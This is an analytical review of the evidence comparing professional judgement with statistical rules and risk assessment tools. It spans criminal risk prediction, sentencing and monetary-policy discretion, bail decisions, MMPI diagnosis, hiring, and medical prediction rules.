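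The evidence that tools predict better than unaided judgement was weaker than many assumed. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the existing reviews in 2021 and found that none had compared the two directly. They judged that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Many had used legal or administrative decisions as a substitute for measuring anyone's unaided judgement.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unaided judgements did. This is good evidence for using a tool, but it doesn't show that professionals should make the final judgement, because the review tested total scores.

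When risk assessment tools are compared with one another, they mostly predict about equally well. Skeem and Monahan cite a meta-analysis of 28 studies, conducted by Yang, Wong and Coid, in which nine tools, including the HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71. An experiment by Kroner, Mills and Morgan suggests why. They drew items at random from four existing tools to make four new ones, which predicted offending as well as the originals. Most of these tools apparently measure the same few things, such as criminal history, an irresponsible way of life, antisocial attitudes and drug problems.

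Most of the studies in Yang's meta-analysis also added up the HCR-20's items instead of using the assessors' final judgements. Guy's meta-analysis of 104 samples separates the two. In 44 samples that included both kinds of tool, the summed scores of structured judgement tools and the scores of actuarial tools both had an average AUC of 0.67. Only ten samples, with 1,031 people in total, compared assessors' final judgements with an actuarial tool. The average AUC was 0.65 for the judgements and 0.63 for the actuarial tools, but with so few people, either method could be several hundredths better.

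*The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) pooled 100 studies of released offenders. Guy reports that it found no statistically significant difference between actuarial tools, structured judgement and unaided judgement in predicting new sexual offences. The largest effect, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.78, came from final judgements made with the SVR-20, a relative of the HCR-20 for sexual violence. Only three studies contributed to that figure, and their results varied widely. Guy contrasts it with about 0.64 for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, but the comparison is hardly fair because the guide was not designed to predict sexual offences in particular. In a 2009 version of the review, structured judgement came between actuarial tools and unaided judgement in accuracy.

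The most favourable result for structured judgement comes from child welfare. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled 28 studies of tools that predict harm to children. The average AUC was 0.75 for structured judgement tools, 0.66 for actuarial tools, and 0.58 for consensus tools, which are checklists that experts draw up by agreement. Zhu and colleagues followed the procedures of an earlier meta-analysis by van der Put and colleagues, which had found that actuarial tools did best.

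There are good reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most of the studies tested a single tool, so the averages compare different tools used on different families. Several of the actuarial tools were self-report questionnaires, while professionals completed all the structured judgement tools. The classification of the tools is also doubtful. The largest structured judgement study, with 15,100 of the group's roughly 24,000 cases, tested a risk assessment from a system called Structured Decision Making. Zhu and colleagues class other risk assessments from the same system as actuarial.

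### Final judgements against summed scores

In a cleaner test, an assessor rates the items in a tool and makes a final judgement, and a researcher adds up the same ratings. Any difference in accuracy between the judgement and the total must then come from how the assessor combined the ratings or from something else she knew.

Across all the tools in Guy's meta-analysis, final judgements had an average AUC of 0.69 and summed scores 0.68. For the HCR-20 alone, final judgements appear to predict physical violence much better than summed scores, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.67. However, the 0.79 comes from three samples and the 0.67 from 30, so the difference may be due to the samples. Only 27 of the 104 samples reported AUCs for both final judgements and summed scores on the same tool.

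Chu, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, compared final judgements with summed scores on the ERASOR, a 25-item structured judgement tool for adolescents. Three psychologists in Singapore rated 104 boys from their files without knowing who had reoffended. For new sexual offences, the final judgements had an AUC of 0.83 and the summed scores 0.74, a statistically significant difference. But only eight boys reoffended sexually. Each of them contributes up to 0.125 to the AUC, so a large change in the ranking of one boy could produce the whole gap. The psychologists also agreed only moderately when they rated the same files. In two earlier studies of the ERASOR, the summed scores had the higher AUC, at 0.72 against 0.66 for the judgements in one and 0.71 against 0.67 in the other.

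The two methods may perform alike because they usually give similar answers. In Singapore, the final judgements correlated 0.82 with the summed scores. An assessor who has just rated 25 factors probably has a rough idea of the total, even if she hasn't calculated it. On this evidence, a professional who uses a good tool loses little or nothing by making the final judgement herself, but there is no firm evidence that she gains anything.

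The quality of the research limits even this conclusion. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, judged 49 of 50 studies to be at high risk of bias. Many researchers also have a stake in the results. Two of the HCR-20's developers supervised Guy's thesis, although she found no sign that developers got better results with their own structured judgement tools. In 2013, however, Singh, Grann and Fazel found that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity of independent studies, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*.

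Nearly all these comparisons concern discrimination. Calibration is harder to check, because "high risk" does not stand for any particular probability. If 30% of the patients a hospital rates as high risk become violent, nobody can say whether the assessors overestimated the danger. This is a disadvantage for a parole board that has to decide how much risk to accept.

### When the score and the professional disagree

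Supporters of actuarial tools say that the compromise does not settle Meehl's question, and that calling an assessor's judgement "structured" does not make it more likely to be right. If a prisoner's ratings add up to a high score but the assessor judges him to be low risk, the parole board must still choose between the two, as the dental school had to with Jones.

This objection seems correct for yes-or-no decisions, and defenders of structured judgement mostly reply that assessment has other purposes. *Clinical judgement in violence risk assessment* argues that clinicians are trained to manage risk, whereas actuarial scales forecast it. Guy similarly divides assessment into describing the risk and planning how to reduce it. A hospital cannot tell from a score of 20 whether to treat a patient's delusions, find him somewhere else to live or keep him away from his brother, whereas an assessor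 who writes a formulation at least proposes an answer. Partly for this reason, Scotland's Risk Management Authority decided in 2007 that assessors could not use tools made up of unchangeable factors except as part of a structured professional assessment.

Prevention also makes predictions harder to score. If a psychiatrist rates a patient as high risk and the hospital then prevents him from attacking anyone, her rating counts as an error. The same happens to an actuarial score when staff act on it, so this does not obviously favour either method. Guy also found almost the same accuracy in studies that assessed people and then followed them (0.67) as in studies where researchers rated old files and looked up what happened next (0.68). If acting on the ratings had often made correct ones look wrong, one might expect a larger gap.

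Skeem and Monahan recommend choosing a tool by its purpose. For a single decision that nobody will revisit, they would use whichever tool predicts most efficiently. For someone who will remain under supervision, they see possible value in a tool that includes factors that can change. Unlike a past assault, a lack of job skills is something a parole board can advise a prisoner to change. They add that this need not involve structured professional judgement, because some actuarial tools also include changeable factors, and an institution could use a score to estimate risk and plan treatment separately.

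The argument from prevention also depends on staff following the treatment plan and having services to offer. The factors in the plan must also be causes of violence, and when Skeem and Monahan wrote, there was little evidence that they were, even for well-tested tools. For example, unemployed men may reoffend more often because the habits that lost them their jobs also get them into trouble. If so, finding them work would not make them less likely to reoffend.

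## The case from economics and law: incentives, error and private information

Economists and legal scholars have long debated how much discretion institutions should allow, meaning authority to decide a case without having to follow a rule. Rules lead to mistakes because they leave out relevant facts. A person who knows those facts also makes mistakes, because she is biased or inconsistent, or wants something different from the institution she works for. On this view neither method is better in general, and an institution should choose whichever does less harm through its mistakes.

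### Weighing one kind of error against the other

Suppose a law fixes one sentence for a certain crime. The sentence is right on average, but the right sentence for each offender depends on facts the law ignores, such as how badly he hurt his victim. If the right sentences have a standard deviation of s months, and the harm from a mistake is the square of its size, the average harm from the rule is s².

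A judge who learns these facts and weighs them correctly avoids that error. But she may be too harsh by b months on average, and her sentences may vary by n months for reasons unrelated to the case (noise). Her average squared error is b² + n², so she should have discretion only if this is less than s². In the table, s is 3 and b is 2.

| Who decides | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The rule | 9 |
| A noisy judge (n = 3) | 4 + 9 = 13 |
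| A steadier judge (n = 1.5) | 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 |
| Three noisy judges, averaged | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| The same three, if their noise correlates 0.5 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| The steadier judge, if she gives the extra facts twice their proper weight | 9 + 4 + 2.25 = 15.25 |

The rule beats the noisy judge but loses to the steadier one. It also loses to a panel of three noisy judges, because averaging their independent judgements divides the variance of the noise by three. Averaging does not reduce a bias that the judges share, and it helps less if the same influences, such as a newspaper campaign, sway them all. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improved forecasts of political events almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods such as prediction markets also reduced bias and drew more information from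 the forecasters.

The last row concerns a judge who knows the facts but misreads them. If she adds twice as many months for an injury as she should, she is as far off as the rule, which adds none, and her bias and noise add to that error. The steadier judge beats the rule only if she gives the extra facts between about 45% and 155% of their proper weight. Sarbin's counsellors may have misread their interviews in this way.

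A noise audit can measure n in the model, but to measure s or b a court has to know the right sentence, and people disagree about that. All three are easier to measure in forecasting, because events eventually show who was right. *Bias, Information, Noise* presents a statistical model that separates these three influences on accuracy, using data from four years of forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored.

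### Discretion within limits

An institution can also let an expert choose, but only from a limited set of decisions. Economists call the problem of choosing that set optimal delegation, and Bengt Holmström set out the basic theory in the late 1970s. The expert knows more than the institution but wants something slightly different. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, assume that the institution cannot pay the expert according to what she decides, so it can influence her only by limiting which decisions she may make.

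Suppose the right sentence for a crime is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 years. The judge knows the right sentence in each case and has no noise, but she always wants to add three years. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives formulas for this kind of problem, and with these numbers they imply the following costs:

| What the law allows | Average squared error |
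|---|---|
| Five years for everyone | 8.3 |
| Any sentence | 9.0 |
| Any sentence up to seven years | 5.4 |

Full discretion is slightly worse than a fixed sentence, but discretion with a ceiling is much better than either. The judge still adds three years to the sentence of everyone who deserves four years or less. Everyone else gets the seven-year ceiling, which is too long for some and too short for others, but these errors average zero and none is larger than three years.

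The best ceiling is ten years minus the judge's bias. If she wanted to add one year, the ceiling would be nine years. If she wanted to add five or more, the law should give her no discretion and fix the sentence at five years. This is an instance of Holmström's general result, summarised in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), that an expert should have more discretion the closer her preferences are to the institution's.

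A ceiling isn't always enough when the expert must work to learn the facts. Ball and Gao (2024) show that also forbidding some intermediate decisions can help in that case. A judge who hasn't read the file would prefer the safety of an intermediate sentence, but if the law forbids that sentence, she has more reason to read the file.

To set the right ceiling, the legislature has to know how common each kind of case is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an institution that knows only the range of possible cases and wants to limit how much it could regret its choice. Unless it randomises, it is essentially left with full discretion or a fixed decision. It can do better by allowing departures from a default decision at random, but a court would find it hard to justify to a prisoner that his judge had discretion only because of a lottery. So in practice, limited discretion suits institutions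 with good records of past cases, which are also the ones that can build the best rules.

### Rules as commitments

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, argued that discretion can do worse than rules even if the authority wants exactly what society wants and knows when its policies take effect and how strongly. Milton Friedman had argued for rules because he thought governments know too little about the timing and strength of these effects. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, an apparent logical advantage of discretion weakened the general case for monetary rules until 1977. It seemed that a sensible authority could follow any good rule without promising to, and remain free to do something else when that would be better.

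One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If people build there anyway, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the protection. If it could bind itself never to protect the houses, sensible people would not build them. Protecting the houses is the right decision once they exist, but people build them because they expect that decision.

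Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best choice when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics for this article and one other. Patents are another of their examples. Once someone has invented a drug, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but a government that did so would leave companies with little reason to invent the next one.

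Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when people predict inflation correctly, and falls by one percentage point for each point by which inflation exceeds their prediction. The central bank and the public both want to minimise the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank chooses | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
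| 0% | 0% | 5% | 25 |
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 50 |
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 100 |

If people expect no inflation, the bank does best by surprising them with 2.5%. People can work this out, so they will not expect zero from a bank that is free to choose. Expectations settle at 5%, the only expected rate that the bank would choose to match. Unemployment is then no lower than with zero inflation, and the total loss has doubled. Choosing zero inflation at that point would make things worse, because unemployment would rise to 10%. A binding rule of zero inflation would have kept the loss at 25.

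This argument for rules does not depend on predictive accuracy, and it applies only where people adjust their behaviour to the decisions they expect. It gives no reason to limit a doctor's discretion in treating a tumour, because the tumour does not respond to expectations about treatment. Prisoners may behave worse if they expect the parole board to forgive bad conduct, so a board might gain by binding itself in advance even if its members were excellent judges of risk.

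A central bank may also know things about the economy that the public does not. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) combines this private information with the bank's temptation to cause surprise inflation. It finds that, under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank chooses freely. The stronger the temptation is relative to the value of the bank's information, the lower the cap should be, and beyond a certain point the bank should have no discretion. The result resembles the ceiling on criminal sentences, although this central bank has the same aims as society.

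### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, should aim for. In Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, it is

interest rate = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2,

where p is inflation over the past year and y is the percentage by which national output is above or below its trend. If inflation is 2% and output is on trend, the rate is 4%. Each extra point of inflation raises it by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation. Taylor (2013), in *Swings and the Rules-Discretion Balance*, gives the example of 1.5% inflation with output 5% below trend, which calls for a rate of 0.75%.

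Taylor chose round numbers for his formula that reflected the general findings of research with economic models. The formula still closely matched the Federal Reserve's rates from 1987 to 1992, apart from a large gap in 1987, when the bank cut rates after the stock market crash. The bank was not following the formula, so a simple rule had come close to reproducing its judgement, much as a regression can reproduce a clinician's judgements.

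Taylor did not want the bank to apply the formula mechanically. A quarter is too short to smooth out temporary price changes and too long to wait if a recession is starting. Estimating the trend in output requires forecasts of productivity and employment, which people can dispute. No simple formula would have led the bank to lend freely after the crash of 1987.

His best example is the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The average monthly price of oil rose from $17 in July to $36 in October. This pushed up prices generally, so the formula called for a higher interest rate. But while the current price rose by $25 a barrel, the price for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4, which meant traders expected the shortage to pass. Taylor concluded that raising interest rates would have been a mistake. The oil shock resembles a broken-leg case, except that anyone could use futures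 prices to check the reason for departing from the formula.

He therefore proposed that the bank's staff show policymakers the formula's result before each decision, or that policymakers follow the formula's general principles without the exact numbers. He counted both as using a policy rule, since the bank would still follow a plan instead of starting afresh each time. The first is a form of what Sawyer called clinical synthesis. It may lose some of the benefit of commitment, because a bank that wants to stimulate the economy can usually find a reason to depart from the formula.

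One remedy, which Clerc describes in *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*, is the economist Athanasios Orphanides's proposal that central banks choose a rule and commit to explaining every deviation from it in public. Mishkin, in *Improving the Use of Discretion*, also thinks that a central bank has options other than a policy rule and pure discretion. The dispute continues, and speakers at the conferences Clerc covers argued that American monetary policy had been much too expansionary since 2020.

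The historical evidence favours rules, though not decisively. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compares nine countries and reports that economies were more stable, mainly in their inflation, when interest rates stayed closer to what a rule would have prescribed. It argues, partly from the order in which the changes came, that the rule-like policy caused the stability. But central banks have most reason to depart from a rule during shocks such as the 1987 crash, so departures and instability would tend to occur together even if every departure helped.

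### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers make a similar distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides afterwards what a standard required.

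Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for courts, so a rule is a better investment when similar cases come up often. Suppose lawmakers spend $100,000 to write a rule or $10,000 to write a standard, and each later case costs $100 to decide under the rule and $1,000 under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 cases. Speeding and bail cases are common enough to pass such a threshold easily, unlike a dispute that arises once a decade.

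Predictability also matters because, Kaplow argues, people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A driver can read a speed limit on a sign, but has to guess what speed a court would later call reasonable. Predictability benefits people who never appear in court, so comparing only the accuracy of court decisions would miss these benefits.

The standard objection to rules is that they cover some cases they should not (over-inclusion) and miss others they should cover (under-inclusion). A speed limit penalises a careful driver on an empty road and permits 45 miles an hour in thick fog. These mistakes are the legal equivalent of s² in the sentencing model. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question from when its content is settled. Lawmakers could add a lower limit for fog, and a court could apply a standard crudely by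 ignoring the weather. Over-inclusion therefore counts against a rule only if courts applying a standard would make good use of the facts that the rule leaves out.

### Whether judges already follow rules of their own

Bail in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, combines a rule with a standard. Under a 2019 court settlement, people accused of most minor offences go free automatically, which is a rule. In the more serious minor cases, a magistrate holds a hearing and may demand money for release only if there is "clear and convincing evidence" that the defendant might flee or endanger the public, which is a standard. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 21 magistrates used this discretion in 22,361 decisions from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates released 17.5% of defendants on a personal bond, a promise to return that requires no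 payment in advance. The rest got a secured bond, which they had to pay for.

For each magistrate, the researchers had a computer list all the small decision trees that reproduced her decisions about equally well from court data, such as age, charges and earlier warrants. They looked for decisions that none of her trees predicted correctly. These made up about 18% of all cases, and the share varied by magistrate from 2% to 33%. They read the records of 100 of these cases and could explain every one. In some, the form contained an error. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or was influenced by something at the hearing, such as how violent an assault had been.

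The researchers then removed all the unexplained cases and fitted a tree with at most five levels of questions to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that judges generally behave like algorithms.

This overstates how rule-like the magistrates were, because removing the decisions that trees get wrong is bound to make trees look accurate. Before the removal, the best tree reached 85% accuracy for only four of the 21 magistrates, and the median was 78%, although the researchers fitted those trees with a different program. The researchers checked 100 records but do not report reading a similar sample of cases that the trees predicted correctly. Many of those hearings may also have contained striking details, so it is hard to tell how often such details changed a decision.

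To see whether the magistrates treated like cases alike, the researchers matched a case with a similar one that the same magistrate had decided and a similar one that a colleague had decided. The same magistrate reached the same result in matched cases about 76% of the time, and two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The trees also differed, and those for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under.

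Two magistrates who each granted personal bonds to a random 17.5% of defendants would agree 71% of the time, because both would usually refuse. The 55% agreement that the study describes as close to guessing is well below that. Unless the matched cases had a very different mix of outcomes, agreement this low means that some magistrates grant these bonds far more often than others. The 76% may then largely reflect each magistrate's general leniency or severity rather than careful attention to similar facts.

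Even if each magistrate is fairly consistent, a defendant faces the noise of the sentencing model, because the county has a single standard on paper but something like 21 unwritten rules in practice, and he cannot know which will apply to him. Where a magistrate's decisions follow a few recorded facts, private information does not justify her discretion, and a published rule could treat defendants more equally. The decisions that recorded facts do not explain are a better argument for hearings, at least where the magistrate learned something missing from the county's records. Manchanda and colleagues do not propose replacing magistrates, and they could not have said whose rule the county should adopt, because they did not examine whether defendants returned to court or committed new crimes.

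## Which method predicts better on the same cases

In more than 200 studies, researchers have applied expert judgement and statistical rules to the same cases and checked the predictions against what turned out to be true. The rules have usually done somewhat better in psychology, hiring and education. In medicine, two later reviews found that doctors were about as accurate as the rules.

### A five-scale rule against 29 psychologists

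One well-known comparison used the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that scores patients on scales such as paranoia and hysteria. Psychologists used these scores to tell psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, from neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as chronic anxiety. Meehl collected 861 score profiles from seven hospitals and clinics, all from patients clearly diagnosed with one or the other. Goldberg (1970) explains in *Man Versus Model of Man* that Meehl picked this task because users of the test believed the two groups differed in the overall pattern of their scores, which a simple sum should miss. The task should therefore have suited clinicians.

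Twenty-nine psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg's rule used five of the scores:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt.

L is high in people who present themselves too favourably. Pa measures paranoia, Sc schizophrenia, Hy hysteria, and Pt anxiety and obsession. The rule adds the first three scores, subtracts the last two, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. A patient who scores 50 on L, 65 on Pa, 70 on Sc, 75 on Hy and 80 on Pt has a total of 30, so the rule classifies him as neurotic.

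Dawes, Faust and Meehl report in their 1989 review that Goldberg's rule, which he derived from other patients, correctly diagnosed about 70% of 861 patients. The average psychologist correctly diagnosed about 62% and the best about 67%. Diagnosing every patient as neurotic would have been right for 53%. The average psychologist improved on that baseline by about 9 points and the rule by 17.

The rule's lead varied a good deal between hospitals, as the correlations with the diagnosis show:

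| Sample | Patients | Rule | Best psychologist in the sample | Average psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| B | 77 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| C | 103 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| D | 42 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| E | 181 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| F | 166 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| G | 200 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| All | 861 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

In sample A, even the average psychologist beat the rule. The best psychologist beat it in three samples, but was not the same person each time. Among 29 people, someone is likely to do well on 92 profiles by luck. Averaging all 29 ratings of each profile removed much of the noise and raised the overall correlation to 0.35, still below the rule's.

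Goldberg marks samples B, D and E as uncontaminated, presumably because staff there made their diagnoses without looking at the MMPI. In the other samples, the diagnosis may partly reflect the MMPI profile, which would make any method of reading profiles look more accurate than it is. The rule's average lead was slightly larger in the three uncontaminated samples, so contamination doesn't explain the lead.

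Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, returned to the same diagnostic problem and identified pattern rules that explained some of the accuracy of psychologists' judgements. These rules did predict the diagnosis, so the psychologists knew something that the sum left out. But they lost more accuracy through inconsistency and poor weights than they gained from this knowledge.

According to the 1989 review, Goldberg had judges practise on 300 new profiles with the diagnosis on the back, so that they could check each answer at once. After repeated sessions that came to 4,000 practice judgements, none of them matched the rule's 70% on the test cases. They had plenty of quick, clear feedback, so the problem was probably the lack of a regular environment, Kahneman and Klein's other condition for skilled intuition. Even the best weighted sum of all 11 scales correlated only 0.46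 with the diagnosis, and people learn weak cues badly.

None of the psychologists met a patient, however. A clinician could fairly object that the study tested how well people read score sheets.

### How large the advantage is

Reviews that pool studies partly answer this objection, because in many of those studies the clinicians did meet the people they were judging. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review of 45 studies found that formulas combined information at least as well as people did, whether it came from tests or from a professional's own observations. Formulas that used both kinds of information did best, so the observations improved the predictions.

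In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger synthesis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. They converted each study's results to a common scale and treated any difference smaller than 0.1 as a tie. That is roughly the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.30 and 0.39. The rule predicted better in 64 studies, the clinicians predicted better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. In other versions of the analysis, the rule did better in as few as 33% of the studies and the clinicians in as many as 16%.

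Two methods can tie by this standard and still differ by a useful amount. Goldberg's hit rates of 70% and 62% would count as a tie, but his correlations of 0.44 and 0.28, from the same psychologists and patients, would count as a clear win for the rule. But if the two methods were equally good, the wins should have split about evenly, and 64 to 8 is far too uneven to be due to chance. Grove and Meehl thought the eight exceptions came from both chance and the extra information that clinicians often had.

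On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2006, when they reviewed 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If that is a proportional gain, a formula would be right about 68% of the time where clinicians are right 60%. The two reviews draw on much of the same literature, so the second only partly confirms the first. Overall, rules typically seem to get between 5 and 10 more cases right in every 100. A therapist would find that difference hard to notice in her own practice, but it would affect many people in a parole system.

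Both teams looked for circumstances in which clinicians do better. Grove and his colleagues found that the rule had the advantage whatever the task, the judges' profession or their experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is the opposite of what most professionals would expect. A likely reason is that an interview leaves a vivid impression and the clinician gives it too much weight. Ægisdóttir and her colleagues found more variation, with the size of the gap depending on what people were predicting, where the information came from, the kind of formula, and how much information each side had.

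Experienced clinicians are only slightly more accurate than inexperienced ones. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* pooled 75 studies of how experience relates to accuracy, covering 4,607 clinicians' judgements about mental health and psychological questions. The more experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. At that difference, a typical experienced clinician is more accurate than about 55% of inexperienced ones, where 50% would mean no difference. Years of practice are therefore a poor reason to expect a particular clinician to beat a rule.

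### Employers and universities

The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula predicted how the same kind of applicants would do at work or in education. The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had information that the formula lacked.

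The table shows average correlations with each outcome. It gives two figures for the formulas because fitted weights lose some accuracy on new people. The first estimates how well a formula would predict if the institution had enough records to find the best weights. The second estimates how well it would predict if the institution applied the weights from the study's own sample to the next applicants.

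| Outcome | Samples | Formula, best weights | Formula, new applicants | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues say that formulas improve the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. That is true of the first figure, 0.44, but with the second the improvement is about 43%. Either percentage sounds larger than the difference would feel to a manager. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, a formula with a correlation of 0.44 ranks the better of two randomly chosen workers higher about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for experts, whose correlation is 0.28.

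The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, before any correction for overfitting. In the other sample, of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later success and the formula correlated 0.54. That small study is the main reason for the near-tie on other academic outcomes. Without it, the experts' average in the last row would fall from 0.46 to about 0.38. The tie on advancement is harder to discount, although it appears only when the formula's weights come from a single study.

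Kuncel and colleagues believe that they have understated the formulas' lead, because they could not correct for errors in measuring performance or for the narrow range of people who get hired. But the narrow range could instead have led them to overstate it. Employers see the performance only of the people they hire. If a company hired based on its experts' ratings, the people whom the experts rated poorly are missing from the data, and those who remain have similar ratings. This lowers the experts' correlation more than the formula's. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because formulas also predicted grades better in studies such as Sarbin's, where counsellors judged students whom the university had already admitted. But 0.16 may be too high an estimate of the formulas' lead in predicting job performance.

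For crime and violence, the most recent synthesis, the 2025 review by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, also favoured scores over unaided judgement.

### Doctors against diagnostic rules

Medicine has many short rules for use at the bedside. The Wells score, for example, estimates whether a patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, from facts such as a fast pulse, recent surgery and coughing up blood. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies that tested such rules against doctors on the same patients, for 13 conditions from sore throats to malaria, and concluded that the rules were rarely better than the doctors.

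They used two measures where most earlier reviews had used one. The first is the share of patients whom a method clears, meaning that it classifies them as free of the disease. A higher share spares more people further tests. The second is the share of those cleared patients who have the disease after all. Sanders and colleagues report 46 comparisons, which one can sort as follows:

| Result | Comparisons |
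|---|---|
| Rule better on one measure and similar on the other | 9 |
| Doctors better on one measure and similar on the other, or better on both | 16 |
| Similar on both | 17 |
| Rule better on one measure, doctors on the other | 4 |

The doctors were better on both measures in one comparison, and the rule was in none. Grove and his colleagues found a very different split, 64 to 8 in favour of rules.

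"Similar" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and many of the studies were small. In one study of 80 children with ankle or foot injuries, doctors missed 6 of the 17 fractures, while the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray, missed none. The numbers were too small for this difference to be significant, so the miss rates count as similar, and the doctors are rated better because they cleared more children. In a study of 165 patients with a suspected leg clot, doctors missed no clots, while the Wells score, calculated by junior doctors, missed 8 of 28. The Wells score is rated better because it cleared more people. The tally is therefore rough, but its errors do not obviously favour the rules or the doctors.

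A second review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), covered 41 studies of prognosis, the prediction of what will happen to a patient. The median AUC was 0.73 for the statistical models and 0.71 for the clinicians, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 (25%) favoured the models, 35 (28%) favoured the clinicians, and 58 showed no significant difference. These comparisons came from only 29 studies, so a few studies with many comparisons could have shifted the percentages.

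The models did better on calibration. Only four of the studies compared it directly, but the result is plausible because a model's probabilities come from recorded frequencies, whereas nothing in a doctor's daily work corrects her if she says 40% when 15% of such patients die. If she needs a probability, for example to decide whether an operation with a 5% risk of death is worth it, on this evidence she should use the model's.

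### Why doctors hold their own

Sanders and colleagues attribute most of the differences between doctors and rules to thresholds. A method with a lower threshold for flagging patients clears fewer of them and misses fewer cases than one with a higher threshold, even if both rank patients equally well. Their published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. If a method's assessments follow bell curves of equal width among sick and healthy patients, then the share of sick patients it flags and the share of healthy patients it clears together imply an AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. The table gives the implied AUCs for three of the studies.

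| Patients | Method | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,138 with a possible lung clot | Doctors | 71% | 69% | 0.77 |
| | PERC rule | 96% | 25% | 0.78 |
| 1,038 with a possible lung clot | Doctors | 90% | 58% | 0.85 |
| | Wells score | 82% | 60% | 0.80 |
| 257 with a possible blood infection | Doctors | 53% | 84% | 0.78 |
| | Leibovici's rule | 97% | 60% | 0.93 |

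Thresholds explain almost all of the difference between the rule and the doctors in the first study. The PERC rule clears a patient only if none of the warning signs on its list are present, so it missed about 25 clots while the doctors missed about 160, but it sent some 6,200 people for further tests while the doctors sent 2,700. Which is better depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary scan. In the second study the doctors were better at telling who had a clot, and in the third the rule was much better at recognising infection, although its inventor ran the test. Thresholds account for some of the differences, but they cannot explain why doctors do so much better against rules than psychologists do. Colunga-Lozano's review compared AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold, and still found that doctors and rules performed equally well.

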